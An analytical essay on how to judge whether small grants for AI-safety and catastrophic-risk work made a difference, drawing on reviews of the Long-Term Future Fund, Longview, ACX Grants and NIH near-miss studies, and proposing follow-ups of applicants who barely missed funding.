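Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere puts the success rate at 30 to 40%, which is closer to the share of the money. Six of the other grants had very little information, and if all six succeeded, the share of successful grants would rise to 74%. Some of them may well have succeeded, because when Sempere followed up on a few grants, there was sometimes work that was unpublished or hard to find. The six include some of the largest grants, and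 they averaged about $48,000, compared with $30,000 for the other 17.

Sempere found the success rate in the table a little disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One forum commenter thought so many successes meant the fund was too cautious. The table can't settle this because it leaves out how large each success was. As noted in another comment, the results would look the same if 99% of the benefit had come from one grant. Sempere agreed that ignoring total value was one of the weaker parts of the review.

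The sample is also small and early, covering under 3% of the grants the fund eventually made. Only one grant in the sample paid for someone to learn new skills, which the fund often paid for later. So the review is decent evidence that at least about half of the early grantees did roughly what the fund hoped. It provides little evidence about whether they needed the fund's money to do it, and Sempere didn't compare the results with those of any other funder.

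### Judging the grantmakers instead of the grants

In 2023, Giving What We Can examined whether donors should trust the people choosing the grants. It evaluated six organisations that recommend charities or make grants, spending about ten researcher-days on each. According to its report, *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can recommended both the Long-Term Future Fund and Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund, and decided to split the money in its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them.

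Giving What We Can thought the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. It also wanted the fund to respond faster and to record better reasons for its grants. Giving What We Can did not endorse every organization it looked at. In the same round, it decided not to rely on Animal Charity Evaluators' recommendations, and it stopped its evaluation of the Happier Lives Institute before finishing.

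Townsend (2023) discloses an awkward conflict of interest in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*. Giving What We Can had started the fund, asked Longview to run it, and written its publicity, though it gave up the publicity work partway through the evaluation. The two organisations also belonged to the same legal entity.

Townsend was impressed by how Longview reasoned about grants, but could check very few results. He compared Longview's forecasts for one grant from several years earlier with what the grantee went on to do, and found that the grantee had done at least as well as predicted. Longview checked its own forecasts only when it renewed a grant. Townsend also saw only one proposal that Longview had investigated thoroughly and then declined, which is little evidence for judging how well it tells good projects from bad ones.

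Townsend saw less room for improvement in Longview's processes than in the Long-Term Future Fund's. But the Long-Term Future Fund was more likely to support projects that nobody else would, while money from Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund was more likely to displace grants from Open Philanthropy or Longview's own clients. Townsend had once suspected that some of the Long-Term Future Fund's small grants were more cost-effective than Longview's typical grant. After studying both funds, he no longer thought so and found no clear reason to prefer either.

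Giving What We Can also said it knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks. This is the closest anyone has come to comparing these funds with a donor's alternatives, but the comparison is weak because ordinary donors had few such funds to choose from in 2023, and Giving What We Can hadn't yet evaluated the one at Founders Pledge.

### A comparison from ACX Grants

Scott Alexander's programme, ACX Grants, covers a much wider range of causes, from fish welfare to artificial kidneys, with some work on AI and biological risk. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* collects news from the people he funded in late 2021 and early 2024. The two rounds cost about $3 million.

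Most of the updates are in the grantees' own words. Of the first 24 projects on the list, six sent nothing that year, close to the share about which Sempere found very little. Alexander filled some of the gaps by looking grantees up, but some of the others may have gone quiet because they had little to report. (Many people also said his request had gone to their spam folder.)

Alexander tried to judge whether the $3 million had been well spent by valuing the results as a venture capitalist would. Start-ups that came out of the programme were worth about $50 million, and an early investor might own 5% of them, or $2.5 million. Only about a fifth of the grants had gone to projects meant to have a market value, so if the charitable projects did equally well, they produced the equivalent of another $10 million.

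He was right to call this a sanity check and to say it shouldn't be treated as a real number. Much of the start-up value came from one company. If that company accounted for half of the $50 million, leaving it out would halve the estimate for the start-ups and also cut the estimate for the charities by $5 million, even though the charities had nothing to do with the company.

His more useful finding was that people with good credentials usually did better than the scrappy newcomers he had hoped to discover. Sempere had similarly found that grantees with experience of the work they proposed did significantly better. This is a problem for small funders, because the applicants most likely to succeed are often also the most likely to find money elsewhere.

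Suppose established applicants succeed 80% of the time but have a 70% chance of getting the money from someone else, while unknown applicants succeed 40% of the time and have a 10% chance of another funder. A fund that made a hundred grants to established applicants would have 80 successes, 24 of which depended on it. A second fund that made a hundred grants to unknown applicants would have 40 successes, 36 of which depended on it. The second fund would look half as good in a review like Sempere's, though it added 50% more. Its advantage would shrink if the money other funders saved because of the first fund went to other good projects.

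Alexander wasn't sure how much credit his grant to Innovate Animal Ag deserved. The group did "amazing work" and still seemed to need more money, but it had already received some from Open Philanthropy.

### Following a few grants

Individual histories contain details that a success rate leaves out, including what other money the grantee had.

The Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles, who makes videos explaining AI alignment, $39,000 in the rounds that Sempere reviewed. His videos had been getting about 20,000 views each, and the nine he made over the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view and rated the grant more successful than expected. It is much harder to measure how many viewers went on to do anything about AI risk than to count views. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from Patreon supporters, and presumably something from advertising,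 so he would probably have made some of the videos anyway. The fund kept supporting him, with another $121,575 for a year's salary in 2023.

The fund also paid for work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for breaking down the activity inside a language model into parts that people can interpret. In the third quarter of 2023 it gave $40,000 to Logan Smith, whose team's results became well known, and $35,300 to Hoagy Cunningham to continue and scale up a "sparse coding project". Cunningham's project had begun at MATS, the mentoring programme, so MATS, its funders and the Long-Term Future Fund could all reasonably claim some of the credit. The grant kept existing work going, which can matter as much as a first grant if the researcher would otherwise have had to stop.

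More than one funder claims the prediction market company Manifold Markets as a success. Astral Codex Ten lists helping to create it among ACX grantees' accomplishments. Asya Bergal, in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, names it among that fund's great grants. Both funds' money may have helped, but adding up their achievements would count Manifold twice. Investors once valued the company at $22 million, though it has since struggled to find revenue.

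Good Ancestors, an Australian group, is a stronger candidate for something that exists because of a small grant. A veteran lobbyist who often commented on Alexander's blog got an exploratory grant from ACX Grants to start an organisation, which became Good Ancestors after some setbacks. Alexander credits the group with getting the Australian government to sign an international declaration on AI safety, and thinks its work alone repays much of the cost of all his grants. The grant fairly clearly led to the group, but it is less clear that the group led to the signing, since Australia might have signed anyway. Alexander himself estimates a modest effect, with the government's attention to AI risk moving from about the 50th percentile of likely outcomes to the 60th.

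In other cases, the small funder's money wasn't decisive. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* includes $50,000 for Ought, an AI nonprofit that got nearly all of its money from two other sources. The ARM Fund lists $200,000 that the same managers recommended to buy computing resources for David Krueger's new research group at Cambridge. Bergal counts Krueger among the best grantees too. But Krueger was setting up at a major university, so the group would probably have existed without the grant, which likely made it larger or faster.

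Some of these stories are hard to confirm. In the comments on *Funding case AI Safety Camp 10*, a former participant in the camp, which helps newcomers try out research together, recalled a follow-up grant of about $125,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The participant thought ideas from the camp had influenced the interpretability research at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. That would be an impressive result for a small grant, but the camp's organiser couldn't find the grant in the fund's records, and the grantee remembered only "some relationship" between the two sets of ideas.

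### Would the work have happened anyway?

The simplest way to find out whether a grant made a difference is to ask the grantee. Fast Grants, which funded Covid research, asked its recipients. According to Marginal Revolution's *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% of those who answered said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant, and 32% said the grant had sped it up by a few months. One of the projects was SalivaDirect, a successful saliva test from Yale. Its developers couldn't get money quickly from Yale's own School of Public Health, even though the university had an endowment of over $30 billion.

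Recipients have reasons to exaggerate, including gratitude and the hope of another grant, and they may not know who else would have funded them. But even if half of the 64% were wrong, about a third of the projects would still have depended on the money, which would be a good result for most funders.

No one seems to have published a similar survey of people who got grants to work on existential risk. The Covid figures are a poor substitute because scientists in 2020 needed money within days and their usual funders took months, whereas someone who wanted to move into AI safety in 2023 could apply to several programmes. Good Ventures' *Support for Career Development and Transitions* records about $7.5 million for individuals between 2022 and 2025. That averages $1.9 million a year, about a fifth of what the Long-Term Future Fund gave in its peak year, so most of that fund's grantees couldn't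 have switched to Good Ventures. But the strongest ones could have, and they are also the most likely to appear in a list of successes.

Funders sometimes point out that a larger funder later backed the same grantee. This is some evidence that the grantee was good, but it also suggests that the small grant may not have been needed, because a large funder that liked the work in its second year might have liked it in its first. Grants also attract other grants. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* describes a competition in which applicants who narrowly won later received more than twice as much funding as those who just missed out. The winners had more resources for writing further applications, and some of the losers stopped applying. A small fund could therefore have an excellent record of picking people whom Coefficient later supported, even if it had chosen them almost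 at random.

A fund can also influence larger funders in ways that a review of its grants would miss. Bergal worked at Open Philanthropy while chairing the Long-Term Future Fund. She learned what people wanted to work on by reading the fund's open applications, which led her to push her team at Open Philanthropy to move faster and look into some areas sooner. If that sped up 1% of the grants made by a funder twenty times as large, it would be equivalent to speeding up a fifth of the small fund's own grants. But this happened because Bergal worked for both organisations, which they later decided was bad for the fund's independence.

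Here is roughly how the evidence compares.

| Evidence | Was the work valuable? | Did it need the grant? | Was it better than the donor's alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's review | Moderate evidence | Very little | None |
| Giving What We Can's evaluations | Weak, mostly about process | Weak | Weak |
| ACX Grants updates | Moderate, mostly self-reported | Weak | Very weak |
| Individual histories | Good in a few cases | Mixed | None |
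| Fast Grants survey | Weak | Moderate, for Covid research | None |

### Why success stories mislead

Bergal lists seven of the Long-Term Future Fund's publicly known grantees as standing out. Besides those already mentioned, they include MATS, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, the podcast AXRP, and a tournament in which forecasters and experts debated the chances of human extinction. It's a good list, but the fund made 297 grants in just two periods, 2020 and the year to March 2023. If 3% of all applicants went on to do something outstanding with or without much help, a fund that picked 300 of them at random would have about nine outstanding grantees.

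Judging the managers' skill would require knowing how many such applicants they rejected, and nobody has published that number. One reader of Astral Codex Ten suggested asking everyone ACX Grants had turned down whether they had made progress anyway.

Failures are also easier to lose track of. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's early managers planned to evaluate past grants mainly when the same people applied again, which would have missed anyone who gave up. Grantees can also ask for privacy. Bergal says 11% of the money the fund recommended between January 2022 and April 2023 went to grants it didn't report publicly. In *Long Term Future Fund March 2024 Payout Recommendations*, Zhang counts another 13 grantees who asked to stay out of the public report, and whose grants total $529,819. Some had good reasons, and their work may have been better than average, but outsiders can't include it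 in a success rate.

People who go looking for bad grants have the opposite bias. *Review of Past Grants* is based on a search of EA Funds' database for surprising decisions, and its main example is a $100,000 grant to Lone Pine Games in July 2022 for a video game about the stop button problem (the difficulty of building an AI that doesn't resist being switched off). The grant's evaluator replied in the same piece that he probably wouldn't make the grant today and that the creator didn't seem to have done very much with the money, but pointed out that he had made it when money was unusually plentiful and good projects were hard to find. A single failed grant, like a single successful one, is not very informative.

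Even a complete and honest record would be hard to interpret, because a few large successes can outweigh everything else. Suppose a fund makes 100 grants. One does 1,000 units of good, nine do 20 each, and the other 90 do 1 each, for an average of 12.7. Someone who reviews 23 of them at random, as many as Sempere did, has a 77% chance of missing the best one, in which case the sample average will usually be around 2.7. If the sample includes the best one, its average will be around 46. Either way, even a reviewer who assesses every sampled grant correctly will get the fund's value wrong by a factor of about four or five.

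This also makes it hard for a funder to learn from experience. A fund that copies the one outstanding grant may do worse if that grant was partly luck, and even if it came from insight, the next one may be five years away. When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its outgoing lead, Caleb Parikh, wrote in *Closing the LTFF* that the fund's track record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people. If he is right, even a very good record is of limited use to a donor once those people have left.

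### Following people on either side of the line

A better test would compare applicants who barely got a grant with those who barely missed one. If a fund's bar is 2, applicants who scored 2.1 and 1.9 were probably about equally promising, so any large differences that later appear between the funded and unfunded applicants across many such pairs come mostly from the grant.

In *Early-career setback and future career impact*, Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. They compared 561 who narrowly won a major research grant, worth $1.3 million on average over five years, with 623 who narrowly missed. The two groups were indistinguishable beforehand on all 11 characteristics the study measured, such as earlier publications and the reputation of their institutions.

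Wang and colleagues estimate that narrowly missing out made an applicant 12.6 percentage points more likely to leave the NIH system for good within ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1% of the papers by near misses who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% of the winners' papers. To check whether this was only because the weaker people had dropped out, Wang and colleagues removed enough of the least successful winners to equalise the dropout rates, and the near misses still did better. They concluded that the setback itself probably improved some people's later work.

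Judging whether the grants helped means counting the people who left, too. Suppose 80 of 100 winners and 69 of 100 near misses stay in the field, and each of them publishes ten papers. At those success rates, the winners produce about 106 highly cited papers and the near misses about 111, which is almost no difference per applicant. Some of those who left the NIH system may also have kept publishing with other funding. A study of AI safety grants that followed only people still working in AI safety could easily get the wrong answer.

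These results probably don't carry over directly. A biomedical scientist who misses one grant usually still has a laboratory and a salary, while someone who has left a software job to study alignment may have neither. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training* lists what unsuccessful applicants for research fellowships tend to do next: join a mentor's project, find a foundation grant, apply again, or leave academic research. There are fewer equivalents in a field that is still small.

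Some small funders could run this test. The Long-Term Future Fund gave applications numerical ratings, and its managers knew which ones were close to the funding bar. In *The Grant Decision Boundary* they published fictionalised versions of grants they had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, but they don't seem to have published anything on what happened to the applicants. Longview's grants would be harder to study this way because it had no fixed bar when Townsend evaluated it. It made few enough grants to compare them directly.

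The funder must also have mostly followed its scores. If managers often skip a high-scoring applicant because of something they heard from a colleague, the applicants on either side of the line are no longer alike. A fund could avoid this by drawing lots among the applications it considers roughly tied. Some applicants would dislike that, but a fund that can't tell two proposals apart has no better way to choose between them.

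The comparison also measures the right thing for a new donor. A fund would make its best grants anyway, so an extra donation pays for grants that would otherwise have just missed the funding cutoff. The comparison can't show how good the fund's best grants are, because they are far above that cutoff.

### How many people it would take

The trouble is that small funders make too few decisions near the line. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% standard of significance, the number of people needed on each side is about

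7.84 × [p(1 − p) + r(1 − r)] / (p − r)²,

where p is the share of funded applicants with some outcome and r is the share of near misses with it. The denominator matters most. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of people.

In its busiest year, the Long-Term Future Fund received 878 applications. If a tenth were close to the funding cutoff and split evenly, about 44 fell on each side. The outcomes below are guesses, chosen to show how much the answer depends on what one measures.

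| Outcome | Near misses | Funded | People needed on each side | Years of applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The project went ahead | 40% | 90% | Under 20 | Less than 1 |
| Still working in the field after three years | 40% | 55% | 170 | 4 |
| Did something outstanding | 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 52 |

So the test can't realistically measure the rare large successes that small funders mostly rely on to justify themselves. Even a doubling in the rate of outstanding results would take half a century to detect. Wang and colleagues needed 15 years of applications to the world's largest funder of biomedical research to get a sample of 1,184 people. Several small funds could pool their data, but they would have to agree on what to measure, and their funding cutoffs differ.

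Finding out whether people stayed in the field is more realistic, though missing survey replies could bias the result. Suppose 40 of 100 applicants who narrowly missed funding are still working on AI safety. If all 40 reply to a survey but only 36 of the 60 who left do, 53% of the replies will come from people who stayed. A true gap of 15 percentage points between funded and unfunded applicants would shrink to about 2. Checking public career records would help because it doesn't depend on replies.

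Asking whether the project went ahead is much easier, and the answer bears directly on whether another funder would have paid. A year after narrowly rejecting applicants, a fund could ask them whether they did the work, how much of it, and with whose money. This would be better than guessing from memory how likely another funder was to pay, as most funders have to now. The fund would need to note which applicants it had referred elsewhere, because a referral is a different kind of help. In the six months or so before April 2021, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund sent two proposals worth $120,000 to private funders (EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021)).

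Following up wouldn't cost much. At half an hour each, 88 people would take 44 hours. One forum commenter suggested setting aside 2% of grant money for outside evaluation. For a fund giving $1 million a year, that would come to $60,000 over three years, enough to pay a competent person for several months.

A good first study would compare the 33 projects funded in the first round of grantmaking.ai with the 58 or more that reviewers endorsed but the round didn't fund. Public applications and grantees' quarterly updates would supply much of the data. With those numbers, the study could detect a difference of about 30 percentage points in the share of projects that went ahead. It would somewhat overstate the grants' effect, because the unfunded projects weren't all near misses and reviewers presumably funded the ones they liked best. But if most of the endorsed projects that the round didn't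 fund found money elsewhere within a year, that would be good evidence that the round filled fewer gaps than it seemed to.
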